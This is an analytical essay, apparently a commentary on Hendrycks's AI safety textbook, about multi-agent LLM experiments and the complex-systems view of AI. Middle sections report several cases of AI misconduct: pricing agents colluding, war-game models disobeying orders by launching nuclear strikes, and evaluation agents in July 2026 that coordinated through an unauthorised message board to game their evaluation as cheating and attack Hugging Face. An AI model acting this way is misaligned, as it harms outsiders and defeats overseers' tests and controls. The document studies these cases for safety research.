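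Akata and colleagues found that models did worse when the players mainly needed to coordinate. In one of their games, the players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. The player who gets its favourite scores 10 and the other scores 7. The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the program 3.5, though each would have averaged 8.5 by taking turns.

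GPT-4 could predict the program's alternation from the fifth round but did not act on the prediction. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In a simpler task in *GT-HarmBench*, where players had to pick the same option without communicating, models succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choice.

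Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call such failures miscoordination, one of the three ways they think groups of AIs can go wrong, along with conflict and collusion. The result supports Hendrycks's claim that interaction can go badly even when the agents' goals don't conflict much. It also shows that a small change in the prompt may be enough to fix the failure.

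Shared resources are a harder test. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish in a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, they can continue indefinitely, and each ends the year with 120 tons. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, work the same way.

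Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and most never made a resource last the full 12 months. GPT-4o did best, with 8 successes in 15 runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, and talking had also helped in Ostrom's laboratory. In another test, groups of GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a norm before a newcomer joined with instructions to care only about its own profit. Successes fell from 8 to 5 in 15, though in one run the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

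The collapses look like the tragedy Hendrycks describes, but the cause seems to be different, because a selfish agent that looks ahead in GovSim has a reason to hold back. Suppose one agent takes 15 tons in the first month while the others take 10. The lake refills only to 90 tons, and the sustainable catch falls from 10 tons each to 9. The agent has gained 5 tons and will lose 1 in each of the other 11 months if everyone shares the smaller catch. Overfishing in this way would benefit the agent only in a group of more than 11. Piatti and colleagues attribute the collapses to the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Results improved when the prompt asked each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same.

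More capable models did better in GovSim, which seems to contradict the idea that intelligence would not help the prisoners. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) supports that idea. In its public goods games, players chose how much to contribute to a fund that benefited them all, and they could join an institution that sanctioned other players' conduct. Conventional language models rarely free rode, while models trained to reason at length before answering did so much more often and earned less. The two results are compatible because better reasoning helps a group when the danger comes from failing to look ahead, but in a true dilemma it may only make the advantages of free riding clearer, as Hendrycks expects.

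*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) gives a newer example of a group that harms itself. Four agents each manage a household that has surplus electricity by day and needs more at night, and they share a reserve that renews itself if they use it moderately. Each agent's goal is to keep its own supply running, and none is instructed to protect the reserve. Even when the reserve renews fast enough to meet everyone's needs, it stays healthy only if the agents limit their use. The title describes the result as "self-defeating over-appropriation". This supports Hendrycks's warning that agents can produce a bad result while each follows a reasonable instruction. But the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma when there is enough for everyone.

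Later researchers have given such agents some of the tools that Ostrom's fishers and Nowak's cooperators used. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites simulations with elected leaders, sanctions and reputations, and studies agents that can change their own institutions. This is a better test of self-government than GovSim's original version, where agents could talk but could not enforce their agreements.

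### Selection over generations

The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros select among fixed strategies, but in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) the strategies can change. Agents start with 10 units of a resource and meet in pairs. One can give some to the other, who receives twice that amount. The giver sees information about the other's reputation, so the game tests indirect reciprocity. Because the gift doubles, cooperation can survive under Nowak's rule if agents know one another's reputation more than half the time. At the end of each generation the higher-scoring half survive, and new agents write their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice.

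Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The rules and the selection were the same each time, so the results show that whether cooperation rises or falls can depend on the model, but they neither support nor refute Hendrycks's claim that selection favours selfishness.

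It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New agents may write strategies that are more or less generous than those of the survivors who advised them. The second term of the Price equation covers such changes between parent and successor, which could raise cooperation even if generous agents left no more successors than others. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection, which Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge, and adds a comparison group without selection. The agents in that study also don't know the rules of their market. Vallinder and Hughes told theirs that the best-performing half would survive, so those agents could plan for survival, which most organisms under natural selection cannot do.

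Hammond and colleagues treat selection as one of seven risk factors, along with factors such as unequal information and the difficulty of making credible commitments. They note that Hendrycks in 2023 viewed the risks of many AIs largely in terms of evolution, though mainly as pressure on companies and states. In the experiments with generations of agents, selection acts on the AIs themselves, but the researchers set the test for survival in every case, which makes the experiments closer to selective breeding than to Tierra.

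### Prices

Hendrycks's warning that cooperation among AIs can harm people has its best experimental support in simulated markets. The two shopkeepers who split 100 customers show how such cooperation can keep prices high. A shop that cuts its price alone gains $50 in that round. If its rival then cuts too, both earn $50 less in every later round than if they had kept prices high. The threat of retaliation can therefore keep prices high without the shopkeepers speaking to each other, provided each round counts at least half as much as the one before.

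Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that sellers run by GPT-4 could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and that the wording of the prompt affected how high prices went. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that wording also affected prices with DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were further from what a monopolist would charge. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets between them without communicating. Simpler learning programs had reached high prices in simulations before language models were in use.

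In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents kept prices high, but prices fell when one of them put most weight on immediate profit. This is what the threshold predicts, since an impatient seller gives little weight to later retaliation. Differences in model size can help collusion, however. When one seller used a larger model than the other, the larger one sometimes set a high price and the smaller one followed.

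Garra also compared three remedies. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting the damages that a colluding seller could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. The comparison supports Hendrycks's general advice to change the payoffs. Yet in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a plain instruction to avoid collusion pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost. The effect of a warning may vary between models, so a regulator who relied on warnings would have to test each new version.

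These markets have few sellers, and formulas represent their customers. Hammond and colleagues' case studies include a real market, the sale of petrol in Germany, as an example of collusion between algorithms.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues in which eight AI "nations" went through a 14-day crisis. Each could choose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. Whether the game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, the nations escalated at first, and none of the models calmed the crisis by the end. The models also tended to build up arms. Peaceful actions were still more common than hostile ones, and violent or nuclear attacks were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms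 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

That paper also summarises a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including some built to reason at length. Better reasoning did not make them safer, and some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) also describes how Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. They also did not distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent. If a model that advises a government has the same flaw, costly signals such as mobilising troops may not work on it.

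The war games support Hendrycks's view that it is dangerous to give AI systems command of weapons, but they are weaker evidence for his explanation of the danger. His flash war requires a false alarm, but the simulated nations escalated even when nothing had provoked them, possibly because a prompt about military leaders and a list of hostile actions led the models to produce a dramatic crisis. Real staff officers would give a model different information and could ignore its advice.

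*AI Arms and Influence* tests newer models in simulated nuclear crises and finds styles of play very similar to those in the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. If the similarity holds up, a simple game could give some warning of how a company's models will behave in a more complicated setting.

### Agents that acted together in July 2026

One of the best-documented cases of AI agents acting together came from an accident. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents running in separate environments communicated through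 an unauthorised message board. Over several days they worked together to get the evaluation to accept cheating as success. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary of METR's findings.

The case shows that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves without instructions, and that outsiders can be harmed as a result. This was still a forecast when Hendrycks wrote. The case also shows that developers can't rely on separate environments to keep agents apart. The GovSim researchers gave their agents a way to talk, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own.

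The agents had little reason to betray one another, because they faced the same kind of evaluation and one agent's success probably did not harm the others. They were more like the drivers in the traffic jam, who lack only a signal. The case therefore does not show that AIs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or whether reciprocity, reputation or loyalty to copies would keep them cooperating if their interests conflicted. It also doesn't involve evolution, since it did not depend on successful agents leaving more successors.

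It is also a single case, and it became known because it went badly wrong, so it cannot show how often agents behave like this. The agents were assigned to find and exploit security flaws, which makes an attack more likely than it would be among agents that book travel. The investigators concentrated on one week, July 7 to 13. In their opening, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* nevertheless criticised the company's restrictive terms of access and argued that the law should require outside investigations of serious incidents.

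The investigators describe one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal did not stop the others. An agent in that position can help only if it has an approved way to alert a person.

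## In what sense are AI systems and the organisations around them complex systems?

Someone studying a single OpenAI agent would have had little reason to expect that 1,200 of them would set up a message board and work together. Chapter 5 of the textbook is about systems like this. Hendrycks claims that AI systems and the societies around them are both complex systems, and he bases several lessons for AI safety on this claim. He applies it mostly to single neural networks, whose parts are artificial neurons, and to companies and politics, whose parts are people.

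He begins with systems that we can understand by taking them apart. A bicycle's pedals pull the chain and the chain turns the wheel, so anyone who knows how fast the pedals turn can calculate the bicycle's speed. Nobody could track each of the roughly 10²³ particles of a gas in a box this way, but they move independently enough for averages over them to give the pressure and temperature. Neither method works for an ant colony. The ants follow no fixed sequence, and they influence one another too much for an average to capture what they do together. For example, they can bridge a gap with their linked bodies, and the colony can find a food source again years later, though each ant remembers for only a few days.

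Hendrycks defines a complex system as one with many interconnected components and with emergent features that "cannot, in practice, be derived" from studying the components in isolation. An emergent feature is one that no component has. Temperature is an emergent feature of a gas, since no single particle has a temperature, but he doesn't count a gas as complex because physicists can derive its temperature from the particles.

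### The seven hallmarks

Complexity scientists have no standard definition of complexity, and Hendrycks treats it as a matter of degree. He lists seven hallmarks of complex systems and argues that deep-learning systems, which are neural networks with many layers, show all of them.

| Hallmark | What it means | His deep-learning example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The whole has features that no part has | Large language models do three-digit arithmetic that small ones can't |
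| Feedback and nonlinearity | Effects act back on their causes, or are out of proportion to them | A little added noise makes a network misread a picture of a cat |
| Self-organisation | Order arises without a central controller | Nobody plans which part of a network will do what |
| Self-organised criticality | The system keeps itself near a tipping point | Grokking, a late jump in a network's accuracy |
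| Distributed functionality | Parts share tasks loosely, and there are more parts than each task needs | One feature activates many neurons, and one neuron responds to many features |
| Scalable structure | Properties change as a power of the system's size | Prediction error falls as a power of model size and of the amount of data |
| Adaptive behavior | The system changes with its circumstances | A language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt |

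The textbook illustrates criticality with a sandpile. On a shallow pile, an extra grain does little. Once the pile reaches a certain slope, the next grain can set off an avalanche of any size. The main example of scalable structure is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's metabolic rate grows with the three-quarters power of its mass. An elephant five times as heavy as a horse uses about 3.3 times as much energy.

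### A small difference that grows

Hendrycks illustrates the trouble with feedback through the logistic map, an equation for how an animal population changes from one generation to the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a share of the maximum its environment can support, and r is the rate at which it would grow if food were unlimited. A small population grows by a factor of nearly r, and one near the maximum shrinks because the last bracket is close to zero.

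If two populations start at 0.200 and 0.201 and r is 3.8, the first moves to 3.8 × 0.200 × 0.800 = 0.608 and the second to 3.8 × 0.201 × 0.799 = 0.610. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with r at 3.2.

| Generation | r = 3.2, start 0.200 | r = 3.2, start 0.201 | r = 3.8, start 0.200 | r = 3.8, start 0.201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.528 | 0.509 |
| 10 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.276 | 0.234 |
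| 13 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.804 | 0.546 |
| 15 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.913 | 0.207 |

When r is 3.2, both populations settle into the same alternation between 0.513 and 0.799, and the starting difference disappears. When r is 3.8, the difference grows until, in generation 15, one population is near its maximum and the other is at a fifth of that maximum. This sensitivity to starting conditions is chaos, which begins when r passes about 3.57. A count ten times as accurate would add, on average, only about five more generations of useful forecasts.

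A system can be unpredictable without being complex. The logistic map has one variable and no interacting parts, so it isn't a complex system by Hendrycks's definition. We understand it completely and still can't forecast it far ahead. To show that the AI industry is chaotic, one would therefore have to show that small differences in it grow, not only that it has many parts. Hendrycks describes feedback loops that might have this effect. For instance, if AI makes decisions faster than people can follow, people may need more AI to manage the results. He gives no equation or data for these loops.

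### Companies and campaigns

Hendrycks applies the hallmarks of complex systems to the companies and institutes that develop AI. An organisation's brand and culture are emergent because no individual employee has them. Staff choose where to apply and often propose their own projects, so the organisation partly organises itself. Colleagues can cover for one another when someone leaves. A project that starts with slightly more money gets better results and then more money. Research moves in bursts after long quiet periods.

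This description is recognisable, but much of it applies equally to a bakery with six employees. The hallmarks would be more informative if Hendrycks gave an example of an organisation that lacks them. He also gives no example of scalable structure in companies. When he applies that hallmark to politics, he uses it to mean a hierarchy of local councils and national government rather than a power law. He does give power laws for cities. Within a country, crime grows with population to the power 1.15 and infrastructure to the power 0.85, so a city twice as large has about 2.2 times the crime and 1.8 times the pipes and roads.

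His other worked example is policy advocacy, which the organisation he heads also does. Support for a cause has to reach a critical level before politicians pay attention, he writes, so years of work may show no result and then a law may pass quickly. Opponents' influence isn't proportional to their strength either. Weak opponents may let an issue onto the agenda, stronger ones may block it, and the strongest may allow the debate because they want to argue against the proposal. He concludes that campaigners should build relationships, keep up momentum and be ready for a favourable moment, and should not expect to know which campaign deserves the credit.

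That advice is sensible, but it fits every outcome, because a campaign that makes no progress may be laying the groundwork and one that succeeds can be said to have come at the right time. To test the idea of a critical level, someone would have to estimate the level for a particular issue before the law passed.

### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Hendrycks writes that emergent features often appear as a system grows. A hundred army ants on the ground walk in circles until they die, but tens of thousands act as a colony. He says language models also gain abilities, such as three-digit arithmetic, as they get larger.

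*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 percent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

Those scores count an answer as right only if every digit is right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this scoring method produces the jump. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability p^L. If we assume the sums have three-digit answers, we can estimate p from the scores.

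| Model size | Whole answers right | Implied chance per digit | Expected wrong digits out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% | 1.7 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% | 0.2 |

The chance of getting each digit right rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and 13 points per doubling after that, so there is no jump. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, but their measurements support the argument. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved smoothly. On a larger test, even the small models were better than chance at giving exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, two all-or-nothing ways of scoring accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed sudden abilities.

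Later work argues that some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models during training and compares their test scores with their loss, the error they make in predicting text. Performance on two sets of exam questions rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain level, on both smooth and all-or-nothing measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several smooth measures, though in very small models.

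*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disputes both sides. Models that differ only in their random starting values may gain a skill at different sizes, some abruptly and some gradually, while the chance of learning it changes smoothly with size. Suppose a model that has learned a skill scores 95 percent and one that hasn't scores 5 percent. If a tenth of small models and nine-tenths of large ones learn it, the average score rises from 14 to 86 percent, but each model still scores either 5 or 95. A company that trains one very large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because training many large ones would cost too much.

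So Hendrycks's example was already in dispute when he published it, and he does not mention the dispute when he gives it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents sudden abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scale and then explains the objection. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the question is partly what a score means for mastery of the task. A sum with one wrong digit is no use to an accountant, so a model's usefulness can jump while its skill improves steadily. Someone who tracks the steady measure may be able to predict the jump.

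Schaeffer went further than his evidence when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". By Hendrycks's definition, an ability that improves smoothly is still emergent if nobody can derive it from the parts. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

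### Grokking takes time, not size

Hendrycks's evidence for criticality comes from *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on part of a table of results, such as division with remainders, and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to find the pattern from the table alone. In their best-known example, the network had almost memorised its half of the table within 1,000 training steps. It showed hardly any sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to solve it almost perfectly.

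Hendrycks gives the step counts correctly but presents them as an example of abilities that appear suddenly when researchers scale networks up. The network had about 400,000 parameters throughout, and only the training time increased. He also describes grokking as accuracy on "general, random datasets", but the test used the missing entries of the table on which the network was trained. The rise looks steep partly because we count the steps in powers of ten, which makes the last nine-tenths of the run, from 100,000 to a million steps, look short.

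The delay also depends on researchers' choices. For this example, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small, to show how late the improvement can start. With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other methods. When the training set was larger, accuracy on the seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. In a related task, removing each further 1 percent of data lengthened training by 40 to 50 percent, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. *Omnigrok* (2022) also produced grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually weaker.

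Grokking is also a poor match for the hallmark. A sandpile returns to its critical slope after each avalanche, but the network passes through its transition once and does not return to it. Researchers still debate why grokking happens. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites one paper that attributes it to the efficiency of the network's circuits and another that attributes it to random noise that frees the network from a state where it was stuck.

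### How well the other hallmarks fit

The remaining hallmarks range from well supported to doubtful. Neural networks are nonlinear, and their loss falls roughly as a power law towards a floor. Neither property is distinctive of complex systems, since the area of a square is also a nonlinear, power-law function of its side. Distributed functionality is the most informative hallmark, because it explains why nobody can work out what a network knows by examining its neurons one at a time.

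Self-organisation fits neural networks less well. Hendrycks writes that a network largely organises itself during training, because nobody assigns jobs to its neurons. But the training program adjusts every parameter to reduce a loss that engineers chose, and he grants that one could see some top-down control in this. Krakauer and colleagues contrast language models with water, where currents arise from simple interactions between molecules without anyone aiming for them. A language model instead absorbs an enormous amount of human knowledge through training aimed at a result. They would hardly call an ability emergent if extensive training in effect programmed it into the model.

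Most language models adapt only in a limited sense. As Hendrycks acknowledges, examples in a prompt change a model's output but not its parameters. In a talk, *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems*, the researcher Irina Rish says that brains are always active, while today's networks are not and are probably much less capable of doing things on their own. She calls this just an opinion. Agents and other software that call a model repeatedly can supply some of the missing activity.

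### Can researchers find the parts responsible?

Hendrycks's strongest argument is that researchers trying to explain neural networks piece by piece have had "few successes", each taking enormous effort. This is a claim about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, so later research can overturn it.

Researchers have had successes in understanding small networks. Power and colleagues found that a network trained on arithmetic with remainders had arranged the numbers in a circle, which is how such arithmetic works. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) uses a network's inner workings to measure its progress towards grokking. Researchers who trained a network only on legal moves in the board game Othello found a representation of the board inside it. But according to Krakauer and colleagues, another team concluded that this was closer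 to a large collection of rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

They quote a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers traced how a full-sized language model produces its answers. Even for simple requests, the researchers could apparently describe the process faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". That supports Hendrycks's view of how hard such models are to explain. Yet a causal graph lists parts and their effects on one another, and describing a system that way is what he calls the mechanistic approach. If the finding holds up, such a model differs from a bicycle in the size of its mechanism, and his claim that it is complex depends on his qualifier "in practice".

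He concedes that complexity can be "a feature of our understanding of the system". Physicists once regarded superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, as complex. Then they found that electrons in these materials form pairs, and the theory became simple once they treated the pair as the basic unit. If interpretability researchers found the right unit for neural networks, these could stop counting as complex too. The claim that neural networks are complex systems is therefore best read as describing what researchers could explain in 2024.

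If the label no longer applied, some of his reasons for caution would disappear, but others would remain. Better tools would reduce the fear that a network has an ability nobody has noticed, because that fear comes from not understanding the network's parts. But chaos can occur even in a fully understood system, such as the logistic map. If small differences between companies or markets really do grow as the difference between the two populations did, perfect knowledge of every network would not make the results predictable.

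For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a system has a short, accurate description at a higher level, as a fluid does when engineers predict its flow without following its molecules. They would also not call a network emergent just because nobody can explain it. Hendrycks calls a system complex if it takes a great deal of information to predict. A language model with no known short description is therefore a strong example of complexity in his sense but an unproven example of emergence in theirs. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities is provocative but incomplete, partly because nobody has shown that the abilities don't depend on memorised examples.

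### Is there a science of complexity?

A more general doubt is whether complex systems research has much to teach. Users of LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, have argued about this more than once. In *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, Ammann (2023) published her debate with a sceptic who writes as habryka. He had several times worked hard to understand a paper from the field and decided that there was not much in it. He asked where the field's "wins" were. He thought fields make progress when their members share methods that can settle a question, and he couldn't see what those methods were here.

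Nora_Ammann conceded to habryka that some complex systems research was hollow. She said the good work does share methods, taken from physics, network science and the mathematics of changing systems, and that its researchers pay more attention to how an agent and its surroundings affect each other. She gave the example of economics, where researchers have dropped the assumptions that everyone is rational and alike and that markets are in balance. habryka then found a possible success himself, an index of the complexity of national economies that supposedly predicts growth 5 to 20 times better than measures of governance or schooling. He suspected a trick, but he searched for a rebuttal, found none, and became somewhat less sceptical. Nora_Ammann admitted that the field had fewer visible successes than she would have expected, perhaps because a successful idea soon becomes part of ordinary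 economics or biology.

In *On Complexity Science*, Baker (2024) complained that complexity researchers simulate toy cases and then make sweeping claims, usually that something is hard to predict. He became slightly more sympathetic after hearing David Krakauer, who co-wrote the paper on emergence and is president of the Santa Fe Institute, the field's best-known centre. Krakauer described complexity science as the study of matter with purposes, or what physics would be like if particles could think. On this view a hurricane is not a complex system, though Hendrycks lists weather patterns as one. Companies and governments fit the description well, because the people in them can read a theory about their organisation and change their behaviour. They might therefore remain hard to predict even after engineers had explained neural networks.

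One commenter on *On Complexity Science* called the field a hodgepodge. Another replied that shallow methods can be very useful, and that he had often gained from redrawing a problem as a network. A third linked to Hendrycks's chapter.

The complaint about sweeping claims applies to parts of that chapter. Among his examples from AI, only the scaling law for language models gives a numerical forecast that could turn out wrong, and developers can use it to estimate a model's loss before they pay to train it. One reader of the debate between habryka and Ammann suggested a fairer test, in which researchers would apply complexity methods and other methods to the same problem and compare the answers. Ammann wanted to see this done for AI risk. Researchers could start with a new safety rule and check whether complexity methods and plain game theory give different forecasts of how companies will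 respond.

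## What does the complex-systems view tell someone who wants to reduce risk?

Hendrycks ends Chapter 5 with practical advice. He draws five lessons from other complex systems, then discusses why well-meant interventions fail and how people might choose better ones. If complexity science has something to teach about AI safety, this advice should include recommendations that developers or regulators would not have followed without it.

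### Five lessons

The table lists what each lesson recommends and rules out. Hendrycks doesn't say what would refute the lessons, so the last column is an inference from their wording.

| Lesson | Recommends | Rules out | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory can't reveal every way a complex system may fail | Simulation and experiment | Trusting a purely theoretical argument that a system is safe | A theory that predicts the failures testers later find |
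| A system may pursue a subgoal at the expense of its goal | Watching what an agent does with its goal | Assuming that a well-specified goal is enough | Agents that split up long tasks and almost never drift |
| A safe system may become unsafe when scaled up | New tests at each size | Relying on a smaller model's results | Small models that reliably predict the dangers of large ones |
| Working complex systems usually grow from simpler ones | Scaling up cautiously from small, safe systems | Building a huge system in one step | Systems built in one step that fail no more often |
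| A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable | Designs that survive a single mistake | Human approval as the only safeguard | Reviewers who keep pace with the AI and miss almost nothing |

The second and third lessons are only about what may happen, so a developer could confirm them with one bad case but couldn't refute them with any number of good ones. The developer would want to know how often agents lose sight of their goals, but Hendrycks gives no estimate.

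His evidence for the fourth lesson is that multinational companies began as small businesses, but so did most of the businesses that failed. To show that gradual growth is safer, he would have to compare systems that grew with systems that engineers built at full size. He also doesn't say how large a cautious step is. If engineers make a model 100 times larger and test it after each doubling, they test seven times, and they will first find a dangerous ability in a model at most twice as large as the smallest one that has it. With tenfold steps, they test twice, and that model could be up to ten times as large.

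That reasoning assumes that the ability shows up in tests. Hendrycks suggests that a system might not attempt deception until it is sophisticated enough to succeed. In that case, tests of systems at every size could look reassuring, and his advice to experiment and scale cautiously would fail.

The fifth lesson has the clearest practical consequences. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of them harmful. A person checking them all in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. Even a reviewer who caught 95 percent of the harmful ones would miss one every two days. Adding an equally good reviewer whose mistakes were independent would reduce that to one every 40 days, but adding one who overlooked the same cases would not help. The useful part of the lesson is its advice to make sure that no single mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, the lesson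 would rule out every AI system, since people build and test them all.

### Wicked problems

Hendrycks sorts challenges into puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A puzzle comes with all the information needed to solve it. A problem requires some investigation first, but it is clear when someone has solved it. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, a page of review questions on the book's website, uses a school timetable as an example of a puzzle and a refrigerator that doesn't cool as an example of a problem. Its example of a wicked problem is plastic pollution, which has many causes and no final solution. When a university campus banned single-use water bottles, people who had forgotten their reusable bottles bought more sugary drinks.

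The term "wicked problem" comes from town planning. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) lists ten properties that distinguish wicked problems from "tame" ones such as a chess problem. Of these, Hendrycks repeats that nobody can define a wicked problem conclusively, that its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that each wicked problem is unique. But he softens the fifth property, that planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Hendrycks writes that trying a solution is risky but often the only way to find out whether it works.

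He therefore calls AI safety a wicked problem, but he also recommends trial and error, which Rittel and Webber thought wicked problems don't allow. He doesn't say which trials are too dangerous to run. His example of drug testing suggests starting with small ones, because researchers give a new drug to a few volunteers before doctors prescribe it widely. Suppose an AI product has a flaw that harms one user in 500. A pilot with 1,000 users would reveal it about 86 percent of the time and harm about two people, while a release to a million users would harm about 2,000. Starting small works only if the harm stays inside the pilot. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so a test can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent.

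Some AI safety problems look tame. Whether a program in a sealed test environment can reach the internet has a right answer, and engineers can find it safely by trying the connections themselves. Other problems fit the description of a wicked problem, such as how much risk a society should accept for faster medical research, and who should decide. Calling the whole field wicked makes failures easier to excuse, because if no solution is ever right or wrong, a company can describe any failure as one more step in an endless effort.

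The uniqueness of wicked problems also makes it unclear whether Hendrycks can apply lessons from beehives and companies to AI, since a solution that works in one complex system may fail in the next. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues that such lessons can be applied if they are adapted. People have long experience of intervening in ecosystems, economies and public health, and the paper argues that starting afresh for AI would waste it. That seems reasonable for warnings about what to check, but it is harder to defend for remedies.

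### Two interventions that failed

Hendrycks describes several interventions that did little good or backfired. In 1989, Mexico City began banning most cars from the roads one weekday a week, based on the last digit of the number plate. He writes that emissions fell at first but then rose above their old level, because people bought extra cars, often old and polluting ones, so they could drive every day.

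In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (2008), the economist Lucas Davis used frequent readings from air monitoring stations and found no evidence that the ban had improved the air. Other data indicated that the ban had increased the number of vehicles on the road and changed their mix. This supports Hendrycks's account that the ban failed, but a lack of improvement is a weaker finding than a rise in pollution. The city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, and Pacific Standard's *Driving Restrictions Haven’t Cleared Mexico City’s Air* reported that Davis found no improvement from that either.

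An invented example shows when such a ban would backfire. Suppose 100 households each have a car that emits 1 unit a day, for a total of 500 units in a five-day week. The ban cuts this to 400. A household that buys an old car emitting 3 units a day and drives it only on the forbidden day adds 3 units a week, so the ban raises emissions if more than a third of the households do this.

Researchers dispute how many households in Mexico City bought a second car to get around the driving ban, and there is little strong evidence that second cars substantially weaken such bans. Wealthier households that drive a lot have often avoided the ban by buying a newer, exempt car, which probably pollutes less. *Driving Restriction and Air Quality in Mexico City*, from Resources, a magazine on environmental policy, recommends tighter emissions standards and stricter inspections, which would make driving cleaner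 however many cars people bought.

Hendrycks's other well-documented example of failure is Northern Ireland's Renewable Heat Incentive. From November 2012 the government paid businesses for each unit of heat they produced from renewable sources such as wood pellets. For many boilers it paid more than the fuel cost, so owners could profit by producing heat that nobody needed. The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme* (2022) repeats an estimate that the scheme's flaws could cost the region's budget about £140 million over five years.

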